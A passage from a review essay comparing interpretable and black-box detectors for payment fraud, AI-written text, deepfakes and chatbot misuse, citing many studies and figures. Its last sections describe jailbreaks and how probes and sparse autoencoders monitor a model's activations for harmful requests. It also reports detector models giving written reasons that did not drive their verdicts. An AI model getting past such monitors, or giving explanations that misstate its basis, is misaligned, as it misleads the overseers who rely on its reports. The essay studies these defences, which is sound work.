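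The reported precision and recall imply that the EBM caught about 375 frauds with 34 false alarms, while XGBoost caught about 404 with 97 false alarms. XGBoost had almost three times the false-positive rate, probably because its tuned version counted each fraud ten times in training. These figures don't show which model would catch more fraud at the same false-positive rate. Fazel and colleagues also divided the payments at random, so they did not test whether the EBM can catch fraud that occurs later than its training data.

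Broader tests suggest that the EBM's result was not due to chance. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets from various fields. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, just ahead of LightGBM at 0.9174. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080. Three shorter models scored between 0.898 and 0.900 on the real data, so shortening the model reduced AUC more than making it additive did.

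Additive models may also cope better with some kinds of change. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that adds up smooth functions of single columns and pairs of columns. When tested on a connected region cut from the training data of each of 40 datasets, the model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. But the tasks were to predict numbers, not to detect fraud, and the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same, whereas fraudsters who imitate honest customers would change it.

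The most useful comparison for a bank is an older one, from *RIFF* (2024) by Martins, Bravo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They compared LightGBM with several models small enough to read, including FIGS, which adds up the scores of a few small decision trees. Using BAF and 3.5 million real transactions, they trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%.

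Their own method, RIFF, produces a list of rules:

1. Train one or more small trees on part of the data, and turn the path to each leaf into a rule, such as "new account, foreign card and amount over $500".
2. On separate data, pick the rule with the highest share of correct alarms.
3. Remove the payments that this rule covers, and pick the next rule in the same way.
4. Stop when the list reaches a false-positive rate of 1%.

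These are the shares of fraud that each detector caught:

| Detector | BAF | Real transactions |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25.2% | 53.1% |
| FIGS | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Best RIFF rule list | 18.4% | 38.2% |
| Single small tree | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Rules that experts tuned by hand | not tested | 15.8% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 applications were fraudulent, LightGBM would catch 252 of them and FIGS 210, each with 990 false alarms. On the real transactions, FIGS caught about a quarter less fraud than LightGBM. Requiring interpretability substantially reduces the fraud caught in these comparisons, and Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few percentage points often means millions in losses.

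The true loss could be smaller. The small trees and rules were trained on samples of the training data, and Martins and colleagues do not say whether LightGBM was too. They also did not test an EBM, which is more flexible than any of their readable models. In practice, the bank's alternative may be worse than both LightGBM and the readable models. On the real transactions, the best rule list averaged between three and four rules and caught more than twice as much fraud as the 13 expert rules. A company that still relies on handwritten rules could detect far more fraud without giving up interpretability.

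Neural networks do not necessarily beat boosted trees on such data. *ConceptDistil* (2022) tested detectors on about 5.5 million purchases from an online retailer, at a false-positive rate of 5%. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, caught 68.3% of the fraud, and an ordinary neural network caught 65.6%. A network that first predicts concepts people understand, then uses them to predict fraud, caught 60.6%. Only its last step is interpretable, as in the concept-based music model of Hoedt and colleagues, yet it missed more fraud than the two black-box models.

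Simple linear models seem to do worse when the data has many columns. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found that tree ensembles clearly beat them on a card-payment table with 434 columns, but the test did not separate earlier from later payments.

### Money laundering

Money launderers move criminal proceeds through accounts to hide their origin. Each transfer may look ordinary, so the evidence often lies in how an account behaves over time. *A Customer Level Fraudulent Activity Detection Benchmark* (2024) tested a linear model on artificial laundering data. The model was 99% accurate but caught between 0% and 8% of laundering cases, depending on the dataset. The paper treats this low detection rate as a weakness of simple models, but the alarm threshold may explain part of it, since the results were not measured at a fixed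 false-positive rate.

Banks can also combine the two kinds of model. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a real bank where rules raise the alerts and a second model ranks them for review. The researchers trained 50 candidates for the second model, including linear models, random forests and LightGBM, and a LightGBM model did best. It kept close to 80% of the true cases while removing 80% of the false alarms. If the rules raised 1,000 alerts, 50 of them correct, analysts would review about 230, 40 of them correct. The share of correct alerts would rise from 5% to 17%, but analysts would miss ten cases that the rules had found.

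### Stripe's payments model

The strongest case for black boxes comes from Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. Stripe announced in 2025 that a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses "by 64% practically overnight". Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that fraudsters in these attacks use scripts to try stolen or guessed card numbers and find the ones that still work.

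Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, gave the underlying figures in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Detection rose from 59% to 97%, so the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. The two accounts agree, since 97 is 64% more than 59.

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it processes payments instead of text. The first version learned by filling in hidden parts of payment records. Further training taught it to represent similar payments by similar lists of numbers. It also takes in the last few minutes of activity by a card, device or merchant. Sands described an attack of 200 nearly identical requests, sent about 40 seconds apart and hidden among a large retailer's ordinary sales. No single request looks suspicious, but together they form a cluster that a small classifier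 can detect. The network is a black box because nobody can follow how it arrives at its numbers.

The figures compare this system with Stripe's earlier models. Neither account describes those models as interpretable, so the 38-point gain does not measure what Stripe would lose by using an interpretable model. Several things also changed at once, including the type of network, the amount of training data and the use of payment sequences. An interpretable model might catch many of the same attacks if it had a column for the number of nearly identical small charges in the past hour. Sands argued that engineers would struggle to design such columns by hand for every kind of sequence. If that is right, requiring an interpretable model could greatly reduce the share of these attacks Stripe detects, but Stripe has not published a test of this.

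Stripe also gives no false-positive rate for either figure, so part of the gain could come from blocking more payments. For another product, Stripe reports that early users detected at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. Those users had added their own business data, such as loyalty status, and better data can improve a detector whatever type of model it uses.

The detection rates also depend on how Stripe counts the attacks it missed. When describing an earlier detector, Stripe noted that card networks don't label card testing, so the company had to develop its own labels. If neither the old models nor the new one detected an attack, the count may omit it, which would make both rates look too high.

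Sands also said that Stripe at first used the new model only to find suspicious payments for human experts to check. Stripe then retrained its traditional card-testing model on the experts' labels, and that model "started doing way better". A company required to use an interpretable detector could do the same, using the black box to find training examples but not to decide on payments. Sands did not say how much of the improvement Stripe could get this way.

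### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Two experiments tested whether post-hoc explanations help fraud analysts decide. Both involved the same three professionals and the same online retailer, which uses a random forest to score each purchase. The retailer automatically accepts purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and analysts review most of the rest.

In the first experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past transactions from this uncertain group, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the transaction data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the score and an explanation that named the six most important features. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, each produced 300 of these explanations.

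Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used 500 transactions for each condition and kept the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could accept a payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers counted referrals as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time. They also included two sham explanations, one naming random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

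The study's main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. In this calculation, accepting a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, rejecting an honest one costs $80, and an honest order is worth $400 including the customer's later purchases.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
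|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

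In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that improvement over the score alone as statistically significant, but it was not significant in the 2021 paper's own tests.

In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly affecting accuracy or revenue. Sham explanations made of random features did about as well as the real ones. Analysts trusted the sham explanations less, and LIME and TreeInterpreter made them significantly more confident in their decisions, but neither reaction led to better results. Asking analysts whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it works.

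The different fraud rates explain part of the contrast. Accepting every payment would have been 50% accurate in the first experiment and 85% accurate in the second, and 85% is higher than every result in the table. But by the revenue measure, accepting everything would have lost about 13% if fraudulent and honest orders were equally large, so the analysts did add value.

The fraud rate can't directly explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. In 2021, recall was lower with the score (25.0% instead of 35.9%) and false positives were higher (19.6% instead of 15.7%). In 2022, recall barely changed with the score and false positives fell from 18.7% to 12.0%. The share of fraud in a sample doesn't affect these rates unless it changes how people decide. It may have done so here, because analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare will accept too many payments when half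 are fraudulent. The difference could also be due to chance, since each of the 2021 figures without explanations comes from only 200 transactions.

Practice could also have affected both experiments. The analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, so changes due to practice could be mistaken for effects of the added information. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the one they were slowest with. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as they went on.

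A short explanation of a fraud alarm may also leave out much of what drove it. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) measured how much of a fraud score depended on the ten most important of 445 columns. The share was 56% for XGBoost and 38% for one neural network.

### Judging the detector and its analysts together

A detector that sends uncertain cases to people catches fraud in two ways. If it blocks a share a of all fraud automatically and sends a share r to analysts, who catch a share h of what they see, the total share caught is

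D = a + r·h

Suppose a black-box model automatically blocks 50% of all fraud and sends another 30% to analysts. If the analysts catch 49% of the fraud they review, as they did with the score alone in 2022, the model and analysts together stop 64.7% of all fraud. If an interpretable model blocked only 46% and sent the same share for review, analysts would have to catch 62% of the fraud they reviewed to match that total. A fair comparison must also hold constant the share of honest customers the company wrongly turns away, which can be calculated the same way.

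The experiments provide no evidence that post-hoc explanations raise h. In 2022, recall was 38% to 41% with the real explanations, although the drop from 49% was not statistically significant. Explanations also slowed analysts. At the 2022 speeds, an analyst could review about 560 transactions in eight hours with the score alone and about 450 with explanations. A company would have to leave the difference unreviewed or hire more analysts.

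Neither experiment tested an interpretable model such as an EBM, whose exact explanations might help analysts more. Results from three analysts also can't show how others would react, and these three had little time to learn from feedback. They told the researchers they wanted to know how each explanation fitted their team's past decisions.

Readable models may be more useful to the people who maintain the detector than to those who review its alarms. Martins and colleagues note that fraud experts periodically change rules by hand to keep up with new patterns. These changes could stop fraud in the days before a black box had enough labelled examples to learn from. A test of a fixed model on old transactions cannot measure that benefit.

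## Detecting AI-generated text, images and video

Payment and traffic records come in columns that already mean something, but text and images don't. The brightness of one pixel or the fortieth word of an essay is no evidence of where the photo or essay came from. The evidence lies in patterns across thousands of pixels or hundreds of words, so someone has to design measurements of those patterns before a simple interpretable model can detect a fake. A neural network finds its own patterns in the raw data, but people usually can't describe them. The forger also has a neural network, trained on human writing or real photographs.

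Readable measurements of text help somewhat in distinguishing AI writing from human writing. *SV-Detect* (2026) reports that logistic regression on surface cues such as dashes, bold type and stock phrases had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), logistic regression on a richer set of measurements had an AUC of up to 0.97 on text from the same source as its training data, but this fell to 0.67 on text from a different source. XGBoost reached 0.9996 on same-source text with the same measurements. The paper calls XGBoost fully interpretable, but its many trees make it a black box even when its inputs are readable.

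### Detectors built on a stated statistic

Another approach avoids style features. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that language models tend to choose words to which other language models assign high probability. Probability alone is a poor test, because an unusual request produces unusual text. When someone asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, a second model assigned the words in the answer a lower probability, on average, than those in typical human text.

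Binoculars therefore divides a text's surprise by the surprise one would expect if a language model had chosen the words:

surprise = −(1/L) Σᵢ log P₁(xᵢ)

expected surprise = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v) · log P₂(v)

B = surprise / expected surprise

L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and xᵢ is the token at position i. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two similar language models assign to the next token, and v ranges over every possible next token. Text that scores below 0.901 counts as AI-written.

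Suppose both models always give three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, which makes the expected surprise 0.80. The average surprise would be 0.64 for a chatbot that picked those words 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and 1.12 for a person who picked them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Dividing by the expected surprise gives the chatbot a score of 0.80 and the person a score of 1.40. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI-generated.

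The Binoculars rule is easy to state and its division is easy to check, but the probabilities it uses come from two networks with seven billion parameters each. The method is therefore a black box except for its last step, like the concept-based models for music and fraud.

Hans and colleagues reported that it caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Three later studies compared it with other detectors at a rate of 1%. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used texts from four small open models. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, used a benchmark with eleven generators and also tested paraphrased text. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, drew 5,000 texts from ten public sources. Fast-DetectGPT, another statistical detector, estimates how much less likely a text becomes when a few words change. RADAR is a neural network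 that its designers trained against a paraphrasing program. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Perrone and Romano: AI text | Same study: human text that AI rewrote | Shill and Nandi: AI text | Same study: paraphrased | Creo and Ranganath: AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 74% | 68% | 1.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 69% | 59% | 59.0% |
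| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 24% | 21% | 1.3% |

Both statistical detectors beat RADAR, the trained network, in every column, so using a stated statistic did not make detection worse in this comparison. However, RADAR is not the best black-box detector available, and results depend more on the test than on the detector, as when Binoculars caught nearly all AI-generated text in one study and almost none in another.

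Having a program paraphrase AI text once lowered detection only moderately. According to Shill and Nandi, word-level changes hurt the statistical detectors far more than the trained ones because the statistics depend directly on how likely each word is. Few detectors flagged human text that an AI had rewritten, but whether they should depends on what a school or publisher forbids.

### People who can name the cues

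Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles were AI-generated and explain their verdicts. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often used them for writing did far better, without any training or feedback.

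These five experts judged 300 articles in five rounds, each with 30 human and 30 AI articles. Their majority verdict was wrong only once, when it missed an AI article by OpenAI's o1-Pro. It flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI, which is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Individually, the experts caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles.

| Detector | GPT-4o articles caught | Paraphrased GPT-4o articles caught | o1-Pro articles written to avoid known cues caught | False positives, all rounds |
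|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram (commercial, adjusted for disguised text) | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 100% | 100% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars (strict threshold) | 96.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RADAR | 66.7% | 10% | 0% | 2.0% |

Pangram, a trained neural detector, nearly matched the experts, while GPTZero missed more than half of the disguised articles. Binoculars did much worse than Pangram on altered text. A looser threshold raised its overall detection rate from 40% to 67%, with 1.3% false positives, but it still caught only two of the 30 disguised articles. Binoculars, which uses a stated statistic, therefore beat RADAR but detected less than Pangram, the best commercial black box.

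The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. One expert noticed the names of invented people; "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles.

Russell and colleagues compiled these cues into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority vote still caught all 30, although one expert caught none. GPT-4o, given the same guidebook, caught 78% of the AI articles over the five rounds with about 10% false positives, but only one of the 30 disguised articles. The experts evidently used more than the cues they had written down, so the list only partly explains their judgement.

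Few people can reliably identify AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary readers were right 50% to 52% of the time, and others in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Experts are also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $2 per article, so having five experts judge 1,000 articles would cost $10,000.

Commercial detectors can also do much worse than they did in this experiment. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that they flagged fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after a disguising tool had processed them. But Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts with only light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. A student who followed the rules on editing would have been more likely to be accused than one who disguised AI text.

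### Language models that give reasons

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could do the experts' job and explain their verdicts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked them to list observations with quotations, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. Across 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was only 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose.

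Asking the models for observations before a verdict made them more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol improved by more than ten percentage points at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose. It costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

Creo and Ranganath's TELL, a large open model trained to mark suspicious passages and give a reason for each, also did well. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 63.8% of AI texts, while a version of Pangram caught 58.3%. The detector MAGE came second by AUC, with 0.913 to TELL's 0.927, but caught only 4.2% of AI texts at that false-positive rate. TELL's training texts came from the same ten sources as the test texts, which may have helped it.

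Asking for written reasons does not appear to handicap defenders in text detection. But Gemini and TELL are still black boxes, and their reasons help a teacher or editor only if the verdict depends on them.

### Images and video

*Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (2026) recounts that early deepfake detectors looked for signs a person could describe, such as odd frequencies, unnatural blinking, and edges where a forger had blended in a face. Neural networks that learned their own features then replaced these detectors.

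*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those learned features can add. One part of the system shrinks an image, enlarges it again and measures how the fine detail changes, because many image generators leave traces when they enlarge an image. With this hand-designed signal alone, the detector correctly sorted 83.8% of images into real, fully generated and altered. The full system, which adds a large neural network and further training, correctly sorted 99.4%. Some of the gap comes from the further training. But even the weaker version needs a learned classifier to use the signal, so a truly interpretable detector might do worse.

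Scores this high on research datasets have been a poor guide to how well detectors work on fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, mostly items that people had submitted to a detection service or flagged on social media as possible fakes. It reported that the AUC of open-source detectors was lower than on the original papers' datasets by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. (Its individual video results imply about 41%.) An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so most of these detectors did little or no better than guessing on the new material. One audio detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

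The best commercial detectors were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The audio figure may be too high because commercial detectors helped label some of the clips. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained analysts are right at least 90% of the time, but they inferred this from how often their own labellers agreed. The open-source detectors were all neural networks, so an interpretability requirement did not cause their errors.

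*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, measures how requiring an image detector to give reasons affects its performance. It uses photos that Google's Nano-Banana altered on instruction, for example by removing a sign. The program regenerates the whole photo, which largely removes the local traces that older detectors look for, and no existing detector had an AUC above 0.58. The researchers trained three ordinary forensic networks (MVSS-Net, TruFor and PIM) on these edits, along with several versions of a small multimodal model, which processes both images and text. They also tested most of these newly trained detectors on edits by a second program, Qwen-Image-Edit.

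| Detector | AUC, Nano-Banana edits | AUC, Qwen edits |
|---|---|---|
| MVSS-Net | 1.000 | 0.690 |
| TruFor | 0.991 | 0.412 |
| PIM | 0.987 | 0.703 |
| Multimodal: verdict and location | 0.931 | 0.669 |
| Multimodal: verdict, location, type and purpose of edit | 0.927 | 0.693 |
| Multimodal: verdict first, then reasons, with adjusted training | 0.872 | not reported |
| Multimodal: reasons first, then verdict | 0.531 | near chance |

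Writing reasons before the verdict made the model little better than guessing, the opposite of what Desai and colleagues found for text. Much of the loss came from the training examples, where the reasons for calling a photo edited always pointed to a region and the reasons for calling one authentic never did. The model's first claim therefore determined its verdict. When that claim pointed to a region, the verdict was "edited" 96.5% of the time, but the model pointed to a region in only 19.8% of the edited photos.

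Putting the verdict first raised the AUC to 0.653, and giving the verdict more weight in training raised it to 0.872. That is still 5.5 points below the version that gives verdicts without reasons, and more than 11 points below the ordinary networks. These results come from one training run per version of a three-billion-parameter model. A larger model might lose less.

### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

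In some detection systems, the explanation cannot affect the verdict because it is written afterward. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes an entry with 93.5% accuracy in which a language model explains a verdict that another network has already reached. In *Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026), researchers attached a language model to existing deepfake detectors. On unfamiliar datasets, it repeated the wrong verdict for 82% to 98% of the videos that its detector had misjudged. According to the paper, agreement on verdicts does not show that the explanation reflects the detector's evidence.

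Nguyen and colleagues found that in the version that writes its reasons first, the reasons drove the verdict even when the evidence they described was imaginary. When they gave the model another image's reasons, its verdict followed those reasons every time. They also erased the region that the model had cited in each photo it judged to be edited. This changed the verdict for 76.6% of the truly edited photos, compared with 36.9% when they erased a random region of the same shape. For authentic photos that the model had wrongly called edited, the figures were 67.6% and 36.6%.

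The version that gave its reasons before its verdict barely detected anything. The version that recovered most of the accuracy gave its verdict first, so the reasons it wrote afterwards cannot have produced that verdict. In this experiment, no version both worked as a detector and gave reasons that drove its verdict.

EviDet, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, maps the image regions that support a verdict of "fake", and its training rewards maps of regions that affect the decision. When the researchers kept only the highlighted regions, the detector's confidence that an image was fake fell by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed those regions, it fell by 0.788. In a version without this training, removing the highlighted regions lowered confidence by only 0.040. A heat map that looks sensible may therefore highlight parts of the image that the detector hardly uses.

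The written explanations were less reliable than the map. Zhang and colleagues checked several systems on *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark in which people have marked the visible flaws in fakes. The hallucination rate, which measures how often explanations name flaws that are absent, was 99.5% for FakeVLM, 97.5% for FakeShield, 85.6% for SIDA and 54% for EviDet.

Rewarding a detector for better explanations does not necessarily improve detection. When *Omni-Fake* (2026) removed that reward from training, the explanations got worse but detection hardly changed. *SPARED* (2026) argues that a detector can learn the phrasing of its training explanations without finding the evidence, and therefore rewards only correct verdicts.

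Text detectors can also give reasons that have little effect on their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of the model's verdicts changed on either question (who wrote the prose and who had the ideas), no more than when they ran the same prompt again. The date was a plausible argument for a verdict the model would have reached anyway. A teacher who relied on it at a disciplinary hearing would be citing convincing evidence that wasn't the basis for the verdict, and the verdict itself could be wrong.

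### When the generator changes

The advantage of opaque image detectors depends heavily on knowing which software the forger used. On Qwen's edits, the three ordinary networks' scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.70, no better overall than those of the multimodal versions that also give a location. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues pasted the original content back over each Nano-Banana edit, leaving no visible change in the photo. MVSS-Net and TruFor still flagged these photos, and did so more readily than they flagged original photos with only the edited patch pasted in. The two detectors had mostly learned to recognise traces that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole image.

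EviDet generalised better, with 97.7% accuracy on four image generators absent from its training, but only 70.5% on the deepfakes in *TriDF*.

Readable cues go out of date too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of 284 text features on 27 language models and ten kinds of writing. Only measures of lexical density, the share of words that carry content, stayed stable. The human experts' cues also failed on some models. One expert who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of those by Claude, whose typical vocabulary was unfamiliar. Another treated informal language as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of o1-Pro's articles.

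The best language models have so far coped better with new text. Desai and colleagues found that the models' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories that appeared after their training ended than on older fiction. A rule requiring only written reasons would allow these detectors, but one allowing only models a person can follow would exclude them. No study has measured the resulting loss by testing an interpretable model on the same texts at the same false-positive rate.

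For images, requiring interpretability would hurt defenders most against generators they already know, which ordinary networks detect almost perfectly. Against unfamiliar generators, fresh training examples help a defender more than being allowed to use a black box. After training on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best open-source video detector improved from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82.

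## Detecting misuse of language models

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime has to use the company's own model, so the company has more evidence than a spam filter or a fraud team does. The company can examine the text of the request and the reply, as well as the activations the model produces while processing them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply anyway, so companies add separate detectors.

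### What people can read in each detector

The most direct detector is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. It can explain its verdict in plain language, but it is a black box, and its explanation may have little to do with the verdict, as with the text and image detectors. Checking every conversation with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could also double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026).

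A linear probe costs far less because it uses activations that the chatbot has already computed. At a chosen layer, the activations for each token form a list x of several thousand numbers, and the probe converts their weighted sum into an estimated chance of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the baseline b. Suppose there were only three activations, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a baseline of zero. The total would be 1.7, which gives an 85% chance of harm. Anyone can check this sum, but the activations have no names, so the owner of a linear probe can see only that, say, activation 1,207 counted against a request. DREBIN, the Android detector, is also a weighted sum, but its inputs are named features such as permissions, so its owner can see which ones counted against an app.

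Researchers designed SAEs to supply the missing names. An SAE rewrites the activations as a longer list z in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the original list from it:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the other terms so that the rebuilt list x̂ stays close to x while few entries of z are active. Each entry of z is a feature. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI, describes an SAE for a version of GPT-4o that has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active at each token. A person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

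A sparse SAE probe uses only k of these features, often the ones with the largest gap between the two classes:

gapᵢ = | average of zᵢ over harmful examples − average of zᵢ over harmless examples |

The probe then computes a weighted sum of the chosen features. An alarm could come with a breakdown such as "weapons +2.1, step-by-step instructions +0.9, fiction −0.7" (an invented example). These contributions are exact, but nobody can follow how the chatbot and the SAE computed the feature values. Strictly speaking, none of the three detectors is an interpretable model. The linear probe has a simple formula, and the sparse SAE probe also has labelled inputs.

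The labels may also be wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether features that correlate with a concept also have the causal role their labels suggest. In one realistic setup, 77% of the matched features were candidates for "acting on noise". The paper advises companies to use SAE features only to pick cases for closer review and to repeat the causal tests whenever they retrain the SAE.

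### Google DeepMind's test on unseen jailbreaks

A linear probe can draw on thousands of activations, so it has many chances to learn shortcuts from its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to be less prone to learning shortcuts and therefore better at recognising new jailbreaks. They published their test results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

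The probes were trained on the activations of Gemma 2, an open nine-billion-parameter model from Google, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some training prompts contained one of four jailbreaks. Others paired a dangerous text with a harmless instruction, such as to count its words, so that a probe could not rely on dangerous words alone. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two harmless instructions that were absent from the training data.

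The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the final test. A probe using the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the final test, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

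Part of the loss comes from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations x̂ had an AUC only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the originals for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the final test, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. With a drop of 0.048, a random harmful prompt would score below a random harmless one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

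Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the poor results:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.
2. The SAE may learn the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
3. Some important concepts may be missing from its features.
4. The SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

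They suspect a mixture of these. Better SAEs might fix the second and third problems, and a person who read the labels could remove the accidental features behind the fourth.

Reading the feature labels had already helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating their original datasets, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The final scores therefore understate the value of readable features, much as a test on a fixed dataset would have missed the data repairs in Rudin's electrical-grid project.

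In an online exchange about the results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing was the wrong test, because even a perfect SAE might not help a probe that merely uses fewer features. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may use. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task and that such a large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

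The linear probe's near-perfect score may not carry over to other data either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect anything beyond the words of a prompt. The probes clearly outperformed detectors that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An alarm threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. A word-based detector is the most interpretable option here, so these results suggest that how much performance defenders would lose by having to use one depends heavily on the test.

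### Why SAE results differ between tasks

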